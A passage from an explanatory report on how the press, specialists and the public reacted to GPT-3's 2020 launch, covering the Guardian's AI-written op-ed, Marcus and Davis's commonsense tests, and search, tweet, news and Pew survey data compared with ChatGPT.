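Some of the people who knew GPT-3 best tried to lower expectations. On 19 July, less than a week after Shameem's first clip, Altman tweeted that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much". He called the model impressive but said it had serious weaknesses and sometimes made "very silly mistakes". He also wrote that AI would change the world and that GPT-3 was "just a very early glimpse". His warning was about overrating GPT-3 and gave no reason to expect less of later models.

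The day before, the programmer Simon Willison had recommended Max Woolf's essay *Tempering Expectations for GPT-3 and OpenAI's API*, while calling the demonstrations "ridiculously cool". Kevin Lacker, another developer, had already published a conversation in which he tried to get GPT-3 to make mistakes. Many of its answers were good, but one was that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. When he asked the nonsense question of how many bonks are in a quoit, the answer was three.

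Gwern thought that failures like these often came from the prompt. A good answer shows that GPT-3 is capable of giving one, but a bad answer may only mean that the user asked in the wrong way. He found that GPT-3 could reject nonsense questions if the prompt told it to, and Chopra added a similar feature to his search engine. This is a fair point about what the model could do, but it is less help to someone who wants to rely on it. Dale argued that if you know some of GPT-3's answers are wrong and can't tell which, you can't trust any of them.

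Other critics were more worried about prejudice. Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, entered words such as "Jews", "black" and "women" into a tweet generator built on GPT-3, and posted the offensive results on 18 July. He suggested that OpenAI might have released the API too early. Altman replied that he shared the concern, and that it was a big part of why OpenAI had started with a beta and reviewed apps before they went live. In August the researcher Abubakar Abid showed how hard it was to get GPT-3 to write about Muslims without bringing in violence.

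Rao warned against too much skepticism. Many experienced researchers had dismissed deep learning, the approach behind GPT-3, as hype in its early days and missed their chance to contribute. He thought GPT-3 was a real advance that worked best with a person checking its output.

### People who already worried about advanced AI

A small group of people who already took the dangers of advanced AI seriously cared most about how GPT-3 had been made. Gwern had expected the gains from making models larger to shrink by this point, but the curves "still are not bending". He found it scary that so much ability had come from an old, simple design, with obvious improvements still to make. Training GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars, which is little for a government or a large company. A post summarised in Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* put the cost at perhaps $5 million for computing and $10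 million for labour, when Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development. Any of them could plausibly spend $1 billion on a model 100 times larger. Gwern also argued that AI researchers' reassurances about risk were "meaningless", because they would say the same things whether or not scale alone could produce general intelligence. That was too sweeping, since a researcher could have other reasons for doubt, but he was right that few had predicted GPT-3's abilities. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann wrote in *Philosophers On GPT-3* that parts of the technology community "hope (and fear)" that the model was a step towards AGI. But the case for alarm depended on error curves and research budgets. It circulated mainly on specialist blogs and technology forums, so someone who knew GPT-3 only from a funny poem or a watermelon button would have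 had little reason to come across it.

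## How the press presented it, and the essay in the Guardian

On 8 September 2020 the Guardian published an opinion piece under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" It introduced GPT-3 to many people who would never have seen a demonstration on Twitter. The newspaper's editors had chosen its subject, which was whether AI would destroy humanity. Other journalists who wrote about GPT-3 in 2020 mostly discussed fake text, prejudice, jobs and hype.

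### How the Guardian produced the essay

Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of Guardian US, had the idea for the essay after reading a bedtime story written by an AI. She worked with Liam Porr, the Berkeley student whose GPT-3 blog had recently reached the top of Hacker News (Tobitt, 2020, *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*).

They prompted GPT-3 to write an op-ed of around 500 words in simple, concise language and to "focus on why humans have nothing to fear from AI". They also gave it an opening to continue. In it, the narrator says it is an AI, admits that many people think it is a threat to humanity, and cites Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could "spell the end of the human race". It then promises to convince readers not to worry.

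GPT-3's output varied in quality, so Porr generated eight essays from this prompt. Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. The Guardian said in a note under the essay that its staff had cut and rearranged lines and paragraphs, and that this took less time than editing many human op-eds. The published essay was a little over 1,100 words long.

### What GPT-3 contributed

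Smith, the California magazine editor who had tried AI Dungeon, interviewed Porr for a podcast. He told her that all the content came from GPT-3's output, "but not verbatim". GPT-3 therefore supplied most of the sentences, while people chose the subject, the position to argue and the final order of the argument, and supplied the opening lines with Hawking's warning.

An editor joined pieces of GPT-3's writing to make the essay, so it is decent evidence that GPT-3 could write a lively paragraph but weak evidence that it could sustain an argument for 1,100 words. The newser.com quiz, which involved no such editing, is a better guide to how fluently GPT-3 wrote unaided.

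The essay is also not evidence of what GPT-3 "thought" about people. Porr told Tobitt that the model had no opinion of its own and produced the words that most often go with the prompt. If the Guardian had asked for 500 words on why humans should be afraid, it would presumably have got them. The essay also included a complaint that publications had killed GPT-3's earlier op-eds, though GPT-3 had never been a columnist.

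Fontanella-Khan was more inclined to treat GPT-3 as a writer with a point of view. One of the outputs included a remark about not being used to readers from outside its bubble, which she called "very perceptive". But people had written a great deal about political bubbles by 2020, and GPT-3 could have picked up the idea from the web text it was trained on.

### How far it travelled

By 11 September, readers had shared the essay more than 46,000 times and it was among the site's ten most-read articles. By 14 September, shares had passed 58,000, according to TechTalks' *The Guardian’s GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI. Here’s why* (2020). The pop-culture site Nerdist covered the essay, as did Junkee's *‘The Guardian’ Published An Op-Ed By An AI*, so people other than technologists also came across GPT-3 in 2020.

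The number of shares is weak evidence of how people felt. TechTalks described "panic posts" on social media about AI writing better than humans and tricking people into trusting it, but quoted none of them. Smith found the public reaction "fairly mixed", with some people excited and others wary. One commenter joked that the Guardian's lifestyle columnists must be nervous. Smith herself was nervous about becoming obsolete as a writer, a very different fear from the one in Hawking's warning.

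### The critics and the editor's reply

Specialists objected at once. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020), published the same day, contrasted the word "entire" in the headline with the human help described in the note. The science writer Martin Robbins compared the method to pasting together lines from his spam emails and "claiming the spammers composed Hamlet". Daniel Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, wanted to see the eight original essays. He thought splicing them together would misinform anyone who didn't read the note.

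The most serious problem was that the Guardian did not publish all of GPT-3's original outputs, so nobody outside the newspaper could tell how much the editors had improved the text. It still had not published them all when Dale wrote about the episode in December. He suspected that some of them read like "acid trip fiction".

Charlie Beckett, who ran a project on journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, thought the article contained "more human than robot errors". He disliked the "tired cliché of 'scary robots'", since the article was about software, and found it odd that readers learned only at the end that people had written the prompt and edited the text. But he thought the article was a reasonable piece of journalism and had started an interesting debate in the comments.

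Fontanella-Khan replied that she had wanted to show GPT-3's range. Some passages were cheeky and others earnest, and she said a single essay would have left most of that out, while publishing all eight essays "would have seemed like just too much". She also said the newspaper had followed its normal process, in which a writer sends a piece and the editors bring out its best arguments. She considered the essay representative of GPT-3's best output.

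This is a fair defence of the essay as entertainment. The comparison with human writers is weaker, because editors don't normally ask a columnist for eight versions and build an article from the best parts. The editors could also have published the spliced version and linked to the originals. A reader who took GPT-3's best output for its typical output would have overrated the model. To the Guardian's credit, its note disclosed the prompt, the number of outputs and the kind of editing, and the critics relied on this information.

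Later that week the Guardian ran a rebuttal, *A human wrote this article. You shouldn’t be scared of GPT-3*, by Albert Fox Cahn, who directs a civil rights group called the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project. He called the earlier essay "computer-assisted authorship" and placed GPT-3 in a line of writing tools that went back to a spelling checker sold in 1981. People had chosen the essay's argument, perspective and format, and he considered those choices the defining feature of authorship. He compared saying that a robot wrote the piece to calling a car on cruise control "self-driving".

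Cahn was right about who was in charge, but the comparison with a spelling checker undersells GPT-3, which wrote new sentences rather than correcting existing ones. He also said that people had discarded nearly 90% of its output. But if the eight essays were about 500 words each, as instructed, the editors kept more than a quarter of around 4,000 words. Cahn may have assumed that they kept the equivalent of one essay out of eight.

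### What other journalists warned about

Hundreds of media outlets had covered GPT-3 by late August, according to Marcus and Davis. Dale found headlines in general news outlets "a little more alarmist" than those in the technology press. The Telegraph, for example, used its headline to tell readers to forget deepfakes and be "very worried" about AI-generated text. Dale found the articles calmer than their headlines and usually accurate about GPT-3's limits. He gave only eight headlines as examples, but several prominent articles fit his description.

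Disinformation was a common worry. The BBC's *Tech Tent* suggested that an algorithm able to write articles in the style of a prominent politician could be dangerous "in an era of fakery". The New York Times columnist Farhad Manjoo, in a piece reprinted as Gulf News' *Artificial intelligence*, asked how anyone would tell people from machines, and quoted the list of misuses from OpenAI's paper. In November, The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020) reported experts' fears that such models could strengthen disinformation campaigns like those around the 2016 presidential election. Porr was less worried in the short term. He told the newspaper that GPT-3 still needed too much human help, and that the real danger would come when a model alone could produce more convincing disinformation than a hired team.

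Journalists also had plenty of examples of bias, partly because Jerome Pesenti of Facebook had posted the offensive tweets he got from GPT-3. The New York Times called OpenAI's filters "merely Band-Aids" on a problem that nobody quite knew how to solve. Allison Koenecke, who studies AI bias at Stanford, thought OpenAI was right not to release the model publicly. Liz O'Sullivan, an executive at a company that helps businesses manage AI, complained that OpenAI was passing the legal and reputational risk on to its customers.

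Writers were interested in whether GPT-3 would replace them. Manjoo had never worried about this before, because a phone's text suggestions, such as "ducking", seemed too poor to replace a newspaper columnist. After seeing GPT-3, Manjoo called it "more than a little terrifying" and imagined being "put out to pasture by a machine". Cahn thought the danger of losing work to it was "largely a phantom", at least for now. Jordan Singer, who had built the design plugin, said much the same to other designers. He expected GPT-3 to save them a lot of tedious work if it could get 70% of the way to a finished app.

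Other articles warned readers not to believe the hype. In MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* praised the model's range and mentioned misinformation and cheating on homework. But it described the results as excellent engineering rather than "genuine smarts" and compared GPT-3 to a scrapbook of snippets from the internet.

### Marcus and Davis's tests

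Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made the most detailed case against GPT-3's intelligence. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague with access to the model, ran their tests in August 2020. Most were short stories for GPT-3 to continue.

In one story, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You can't smell it because you have a cold, but you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer whose suit trousers are stained remembers owning a stylish bathing suit, and in GPT-3's continuation the lawyer wears it to court.

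Marcus and Davis called GPT-3 "a fluent spouter of bullshit" and argued that it had learned how people use words but nothing about the things the words refer to. Stories about someone who can't smell a drink and swallows it anyway often end in death, so GPT-3 wrote that the drinker died. When they turned the juice story into a multiple-choice question with a long introduction about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly answered that the drink was safe. They did not find this reassuring, because a user can't know in advance which wording will produce the right answer.

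Marcus and Davis's article printed six failures and linked to the full results, which they published for the sake of disclosure. The full results were more mixed. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests. In one of the successes, GPT-3 correctly answered that drinking cranberry juice with a teaspoon of bleach in it would put you in hospital.

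These totals are not a fair score either. Marcus and Davis wrote the tests to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon and dropped those the game answered reasonably, without keeping a record of them. Some of the remaining tests were near duplicates. They called the numbers "essentially meaningless" and discouraged other researchers from using the tests to measure progress.

The choice of which answers to print also mattered, because in two cases where GPT-3 gave one good answer and one bad one, the article printed only the bad one. Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt twice, once at a setting that always gives the most probable text and once with some randomness. In one story, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3's answer at the first setting was to cut the door in half with a table saw. At the second, it was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success.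 In a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, the first setting gave a sensible answer and the second produced an irrelevant history of a cremation association.

Failures such as GPT-3 sometimes treating grape juice as deadly are good evidence that the system was unreliable, however good its other answers were. But they are much weaker evidence for Marcus and Davis's larger claim, that GPT-3 learned correlations between words "and nothing more". *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, retried questions that Marcus had earlier used against GPT-2. The writer introduced them as a conversation with Stephen Hawking, who would answer correctly even if the questions were silly, and GPT-3 handled them all well. The writer concluded that GPT-3 had some common sense, though less than an adult human.

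### Extinction as a joke, a prompt and a serious claim

Only two of the following six pieces mention a threat to humanity at all.

| Piece | Date in 2020 | Main worries | Threat to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review | 20 July | Hateful language, misinformation, cheating, hype | Not mentioned |
| BBC | 24 July | Fake articles, toxic language, hype | Mentioned as an exaggeration |
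| Manjoo's column | 29 July | Misuse, bias, lost writing jobs | Not mentioned |
| Marcus and Davis | 22 August | Unreliable answers, OpenAI's secrecy | Not mentioned |
| The Guardian's essay | 8 September | Whether humans should fear AI | Main subject, set by the prompt |
| The New York Times | 24 November | Bias, disinformation | Not mentioned |

The BBC's mention of a threat to humanity came from Pesenti, who mocked OpenAI's inconsistency in considering GPT-2 "too big a threat to humanity" to release and then offering the more powerful GPT-3 to businesses. The BBC's presenter reused the phrase to ask whether GPT-3, "far from being a threat to humanity", was even as clever as it looked.

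Six well-known pieces can't show how often the press as a whole raised concerns about AI. Dale, describing the coverage as a whole, wrote that awe was sometimes followed by concern for humanity's future, and then by a recognition that "we're still a long way from Skynet", the AI that tries to exterminate people in the Terminator films. Some journalists evidently raised the concern, but by his account they usually dismissed it.

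The Guardian's essay brought the possibility of extinction to the most readers, and many of them responded with jokes. Junkee added "And We're Terrified" to its headline and called the essay one of the least convincing op-eds it had read in a while. In a MetaFilter thread about GPT-3 titled *Murderbot, is that you?* (2020), a user named theodolite wrote that the essay sounded like an AI from a science-fiction novel because GPT-3 was "regurgitating" a thousand such novels.

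One passage was closer to a real argument. Despite its instructions, GPT-3 wrote, "I know that I will not be able to avoid destroying humankind", and explained that humans would program it to pursue "misguided human goals". Many people who worry about existential risk similarly fear that a powerful AI will do great harm by pursuing goals its makers specified badly. But GPT-3 gave no reasons to believe this, and the rest of the essay argued the opposite, so readers had no reason to take the passage more seriously than GPT-3's complaints about its rejected op-eds. Nerdist treated it as an "error in reasoning".

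People were making serious claims about advanced AI elsewhere. In late July, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk predicted that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years (OrissaPOST, *Artificial Intelligence will beat humans in 5 years, says Elon Musk*, 2020). He was talking about AI in general, and added that this didn't mean "everything goes to hell", only that things would get "unstable or weird". On LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you* described "lots of people worrying in earnest" that the first superhuman AI would be a model like GPT-3. It also said that people who weren't scared tended to shrug at how predictably such models improved with size.

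### Did the experts talk people out of worrying?

Press coverage may have reassured readers to some extent. Readers alarmed by a headline often found an expert quoted lower down saying that GPT-3 was not intelligent. Altman, the head of the company that made it, gave journalists a similar quotation in his tweet about the hype. Smith admitted that the Guardian's essay scared her, then reported that people who understood the technology thought her fear was unfounded.

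But this is one writer's experience, and she was afraid for her job. Reassurance about GPT-3's intelligence also didn't make disinformation or bias less worrying. A machine that writes fluently without understanding is arguably a better tool for spam than for most honest purposes. Experts could calm fears of extinction only in people who already had them, and the press had given readers few arguments for such fears. The experts probably had more effect on journalists. A reporter who had just heard that GPT-3 was no step towards general AI had little reason to ask what a much more capable successor might do.

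The criticism was mostly fair as a description of the model in 2020. The New York Times estimated that GPT-3 failed about as often as it succeeded, and its conversation broke down after a few exchanges. Michael Wooldridge, who led AI research at Oxford's computer science department, told the BBC that it clearly did not understand what it was doing. The scrapbook comparison was less fair, since copying could not easily explain GPT-3's arithmetic or its use of invented words.

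The critics' predictions about where GPT-3 would lead were less well supported than their descriptions of what it was. Wooldridge said that it did not "represent an advance toward general AI", and MIT Technology Review said in a subheading that it "won't bring us closer to true intelligence". Even Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president for research, told The New York Times that although more computing power and data could still improve the technique, it might be close to running out of "juice", and that machines able to mimic the human brain would require entirely new ideas. These were reasonable guesses, but GPT-3's silly mistakes were poor evidence for them, because a larger or better-trained model might not make the same mistakes.

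In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the six published failures to a newer version of GPT-3 and scored it at 4.5 out of 6 (Alexander 2022, *My Bet*). Its answers included removing the legs of the dining table and taking a sip to see whether grape juice had ruined the taste of the cranberry juice. Alexander accepted that Marcus might still be right about some deeper kind of intelligence, but argued that each failure Marcus cited was fixed within a year or two.

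Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but not decline. They ran 80 of their old examples on the newer version and counted 50% as successes, up from 45% in 2020. With so few tests, a difference that small could easily be chance. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, there are seven frogs, but in 2022 it answered five. Davis and Marcus did find that the newer version stayed on topic better and gave far fewer absurd answers, and that its mistakes were subtler.

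## How much attention and concern it drew, as measured

The Guardian essay was shared tens of thousands of times, which shows that people noticed GPT-3, but that figure covers only one article. Counts of searches, tweets and news stories give a broader picture of the attention GPT-3 drew, and surveys give some idea of how worried people were about AI.

### Web searches

Google Trends, Google's public tool for search data, sets the busiest moment on a graph to 100 and shows every other point as a percentage of that. This can show that people searched for one subject twice as often as another, but not whether they made thousands of searches or millions. On a graph that includes ChatGPT, a burst of interest one hundredth the size of ChatGPT's peak would be almost invisible.

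*How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) compared searches for OpenAI and ChatGPT with searches for familiar subjects. It appeared in February on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. From OpenAI's founding in December 2015 until ChatGPT's release, Americans usually searched for the company less than for Blockbuster Video, a chain that closed in 2014. In the months after the release, searches for OpenAI rose about fifteenfold, to roughly the level of Samsung. Americans also searched for ChatGPT more than for Taylor Swift, but only about a third as much as for the word game Wordle.

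The word "usually" allows for a brief peak in the summer of 2020. The comparison also uses the company's name, so it may miss people who searched only for GPT-3. Even so, if OpenAI still drew fewer searches than a defunct video chain in most months, GPT-3 had not made it a household name.

Interest in AI as a whole also changed little in 2020. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) found that searches for AI, in the United States and worldwide, stayed roughly steady from May 2020 until about December 2022. For most of the decade before 2023, people around the world searched for AI about as often as for dinosaurs. By February 2023, they searched for it about as often as for birds, and searches had roughly tripled since OpenAI announced the beta of its image generator DALL-E 2 less than a year earlier. Most of that rise probably came after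 ChatGPT's release.

Search data probably exaggerates how much more attention ChatGPT's launch drew than GPT-3's. Many people who typed "ChatGPT" into Google presumably wanted to use it. Someone who looked up GPT-3 in 2020 would have found articles and a waiting list, and had less reason to search again.

Stewart also looked at searches about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. These had roughly quadrupled in two years, but from such a low base that the subject was still about as obscure as colonising the moon. Stewart could not tell by eye whether DALL-E 2 or ChatGPT had affected them. Alignment is the closest of these search topics to existential risk, but searches for it are a weak measure of fear because "alignment" is a specialist's word. Someone frightened by a headline would be more likely to ask Google whether AI is going to kill everyone.

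### Tweets

Tweets allow a more direct comparison because researchers can count those that name each model. Miyazaki and colleagues collected English tweets up to 26 March 2023, leaving out retweets and many apparently automated accounts. Each daily average below is the total number of tweets divided by the number of days since the model's release.

| Model or product | Released | Tweets | Average per day |
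|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 30,397 | 20 |
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | 237,190 | 230 |
| Midjourney, an image generator | 21 March 2022 | 350,419 | 940 |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 1,751,065 | 15,000 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 245,174 | 19,000 |

On average, people tweeted about ChatGPT more than 60 times as often as about GPT-3. GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model, drew more tweets in under two weeks than GPT-3 had in almost three years.

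These averages are rough. They spread GPT-3's tweets evenly over a long period, which understates the attention it got at launch, because people must have posted far more in July 2020 than in an ordinary month. The total also includes tweets from after ChatGPT's release, when some people probably mentioned GPT-3 only to explain what ChatGPT was, so the average overstates how much people discussed GPT-3 before then. Neither problem could plausibly account for a sixtyfold difference.

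Miyazaki and colleagues also took a random tenth of all tweets and counted the people using the hashtags #AI and #ArtificialIntelligence each week. The number stayed about level from May 2020 until around December 2022, then rose quickly. The excitement over GPT-3 in July 2020 was therefore too small, or too confined to people who were already tweeting about AI, to change the count.

The tweets don't suggest much fear either. The researchers used a language model to score how positive or negative each tweet was, then compared people's tweets about AI tools with what people in the same occupation normally posted. In tweets about GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, taken as a group, people in all 30 occupations were more positive than usual. Illustrators, who were angry that image generators had learned from their work without consent, were by far the most negative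 about AI tools overall. Twitter users are not typical of the public, and people may post cheerful tweets despite private doubts. But if GPT-3 had caused much alarm, some of it should have appeared in these tweets.

### News stories

GPT-3's news coverage is harder to measure, because the best evidence from 2020 is the judgement of specialists. In August, Reiter (2020), a researcher who works on software that turns data into text, wrote of "huge media interest and coverage" and credited a brilliant marketing campaign. In December, Dale called GPT-3 clearly the most significant AI news event of the year, measured by column inches. Neither published a count, and both worked in language technology, so they were more likely than most people to notice these stories.

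The AI Index gives a different picture. It lists the five news topics about the ethical use of AI that got the most attention in 2020:

- the European Commission's white paper on AI
- Google's dismissal of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru
- a United Nations committee on AI ethics
- the Vatican's plan for AI ethics
- IBM's departure from the facial recognition business

GPT-3 is not on the list. This doesn't contradict Dale. GPT-3 could have been the biggest AI story of the year even so, because many articles about it described what it could do and would not count as ethics stories.

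Even the biggest AI story of 2020 may not have drawn much attention. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites an earlier study by Nguyen and Hekman, which found that reporting on AI in well-regarded English-language outlets had declined after peaking in 2018.

Researchers have counted ChatGPT's coverage much more thoroughly than GPT-3's. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) reports 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023. Ryazanov and colleagues searched 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without paywalls, including the BBC, CNN, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The average number of articles mentioning AI or ChatGPT rose from 132 a month in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 842 a month in the six months after. The true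 increase could be somewhat smaller, because they found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

Their "before" period began in mid-2022, two years after GPT-3's launch, so it shows how much AI news there was just before ChatGPT but not how much coverage GPT-3 had received. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to covering both launches, with 24,827 articles about language models from January 2018 to November 2023. But its published timeline starts in November 2022, so it gives no figure for 2020.

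According to Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* (2023), more than a million people had used ChatGPT within days of its release, but online news coverage only really picked up in January and February. By then Microsoft had put a chatbot into its search engine, Google had announced a rival, and television stations were running stories almost daily. Six months after its release, ChatGPT was getting far more coverage than virtual reality or deepfakes, and about as much as Bitcoin had in 2021.

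The GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search* found that news mentions of ChatGPT and searches for it rose almost together, so it is hard to tell whether people searched because they had seen the news or journalists wrote because people were interested. The finding also gives some reason to think that the flat search figures of 2020 reflect coverage that did not reach a wide audience, even if it looked extensive to specialists.

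Despite heavy coverage of ChatGPT, about half of voters in an April 2023 Fox News poll said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI programs like it, Columbia Journalism Review reported. Almost certainly, far fewer people knew of GPT-3 in 2020.

### How worried the news sounded

Ryazanov and colleagues also measured how often the articles used language about danger, including words related to risk, crime, weapons and deception. The share of articles with at least one such passage rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% after. At the monthly averages above, that is a rise from about 50 articles a month to about 377. Most of the increase came from the growth in AI news overall, since the share rose by only about a fifth.

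The meaning of these passages changed more than their frequency. Two people read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. They judged that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from after. In the rest of the earlier sentences, AI was helping against a danger or the sentence was neutral. Readers therefore saw many more articles that presented AI as a threat after ChatGPT. The press had covered the dangers of AI before then, but a casual reader could easily have missed them.

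One study suggests that GPT-3 made AI news gloomier. Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, used software to score how positive or negative the words were in 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. The tone of AI news showed no clear trend in the 30 days before OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, then became steadily more negative over the next 30 days. The trend did not shift significantly around ChatGPT's release.

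GPT-3 is an unlikely cause of this decline. The articles were about AI in general, and the period measured after the paper's release ended in late June 2020, before demonstrations of GPT-3 went viral. IBM's exit from facial recognition, one of the year's main AI ethics stories, came in the same weeks, and an argument about police surveillance would by itself lower the tone of AI news.

### Surveys

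The best survey evidence from between the launches of GPT-3 and ChatGPT is a Pew Research Center poll. According to The Jerusalem Post, it surveyed 10,260 US adults from 1 to 7 November 2021. One question asked how they felt about "the increased use of artificial intelligence computer programs in daily life". Pew Research Center (2022) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited, 18% more excited than concerned, and 45% equally concerned and excited.

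Before ChatGPT, twice as many Americans leaned towards concern about AI as towards excitement, but they were probably not thinking of GPT-3. Pew introduced the question by giving recognising speech and pictures as examples of what AI does. The survey also covered six particular developments, none of which involves a machine that writes: facial recognition, social media algorithms, driverless cars, robotic exoskeletons, computer chip implants in the brain and gene editing.

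Pew Research Center also asked people for the main reason for their answer. Some of those who were concerned feared that people would misuse AI or rely on it too much. Those who were excited mentioned saving time, improving society and making work safer. Misuse and over-reliance are fair worries about GPT-3, but they apply just as well to face recognition cameras or driverless cars.

Pew asked about concern and excitement again in late 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release. The answers about concern had barely changed, according to Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023). The survey also tested whether people recognised AI in everyday things such as fitness trackers, chatbots and email spam filters (TechNewsLit, 2023).

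| Feeling about more AI in daily life | November 2021 | Late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% |

OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 less than two weeks after the first of these surveys, and several image generators came out before the second. Developers gained much easier access to AI that could write and draw, but Americans as a whole were no more worried about AI than before.

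Pew's question measures the balance between concern and excitement, so a mildly uneasy person with no enthusiasm counts as "more concerned", while someone who is both very worried and very excited counts as "equally concerned and excited". Pew did not ask about GPT-3 or extinction, and a person who fears the end of humanity gives the same answer as one who dislikes targeted advertising. Pew first asked the question about 17 months after the GPT-3 paper, so there is no earlier result to show whether GPT-3 raised concern about AI by a few points in the summer of 2020.

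They also did not measure concern about GPT-3. The evidence that it caused little worry is indirect: the flat search figures, the mostly positive tweets, and its absence from the year's main AI ethics stories. Together these are good evidence that there was no mass alarm, but they cannot show how much GPT-3 worried the people who had heard of it.

### How large the gap was

ChatGPT probably received at least ten times as much public attention as GPT-3, and possibly much more. The figures range from six times as many articles about AI to more than 60 times as many tweets. Only the tweet counts compare GPT-3 with ChatGPT directly. The other figures compare attention to OpenAI or to AI in general before and after ChatGPT.

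The gap in concern looks smaller than the gap in attention. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). If concern in 2020 was close to its 2021 level, which Pew's data cannot confirm, then many Americans were already uneasy about AI when GPT-3 appeared, and most of them had probably never heard of GPT-3.

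There is too little evidence here to measure the gap in fear of extinction. Searches about alignment were rare both before and after ChatGPT, and Pew's question does not separate fear of extinction from other fears. The pandemic and the lack of a public product therefore mainly need to explain why so few people noticed GPT-3.

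## Whether the pandemic crowded it out

GPT-3 came out in a year full of major news. When OpenAI published its paper on 28 May 2020, governments in much of the world had closed schools and workplaces to slow COVID-19. Three days earlier, a police officer in Minneapolis had killed George Floyd, and protests were spreading across the United States. The presidential election took up much of the autumn. GPT-3 almost certainly lost some attention to these events, but if the loss was small, the pandemic is only a minor part of why the launch caused little public concern.

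The pandemic could have limited concern about GPT-3 in two ways. It could have crowded other subjects out of the news and people's conversations, so that fewer people heard of GPT-3, and it could have used up people's capacity for worry, so that those who did hear of it worried less. Researchers have studied both effects, mostly in the case of climate change. They have good evidence that the pandemic reduced attention to other subjects, but much weaker evidence that it reduced worry about them.

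### Competition for attention

The idea that issues compete for attention comes from research on agenda-setting, the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) described the competition as a zero-sum game, in which one issue gains only what others lose. An American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes, excluding commercials, which was enough for 12 to 15 stories. Cable channels and specialist magazines had added more news, but people had no more time to follow it. Survey respondents named no more than four or five important issues on average, even when they could list as many as they liked.

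Zhu tested the theory on three issues that worried Americans in 1990 and 1991: the budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. Zhu compared 48 weeks of coverage, on the front page of The New York Times and the three main evening newscasts, with polls on the most important problem facing the country. News about the war drew concern away from the deficit and vice versa, but news about either one increased concern about the recession. Zhu's explanation was that reporters often speculated about how the war or the deficit would affect the economy. Coverage of one issue could therefore increase concern about another if journalists connected the two.

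These polls probably exaggerate the competition, because someone who starts naming the war as the most important problem has to stop naming the deficit, even if they are still as worried about it. Still, the pattern seems common. Zhu and a colleague, Winson Peng, later studied about 60 years of the American public agenda and found that competition between issues prevailed over cooperation and coexistence, according to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), an announcement from their research centre.

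In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg found a cleaner way to show that big stories push out smaller ones, using 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. Earthquakes and floods happen regardless of what else is in the news, so if they get less coverage during the Olympics, the Olympics are probably the reason. In May 1999, a storm killed 278 people in India on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm. A storm of similar size about a year earlier, on a quieter day, had made the news.

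The networks covered only about 10% of the disasters. A disaster's chance of coverage fell by four percentage points when they spent 2.4 minutes more than usual on the day's top three stories, according to results quoted in *Natural disasters and news media bias* (2017). The effect was largest for disasters that were only just newsworthy. In July 2020, a television editor would probably have considered a program that could write web pages and parodies only just newsworthy at best.

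### Competition for worry

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 1997 book chapter by the psychologist Elke Weber, who wanted to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Researchers later used the hypothesis to explain why, after the 2008 recession, more people doubted that climate change was real or serious.

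The pandemic could instead have made people more receptive to warnings about AI. A frightening event might leave people more anxious in general, and so more worried about other dangers.

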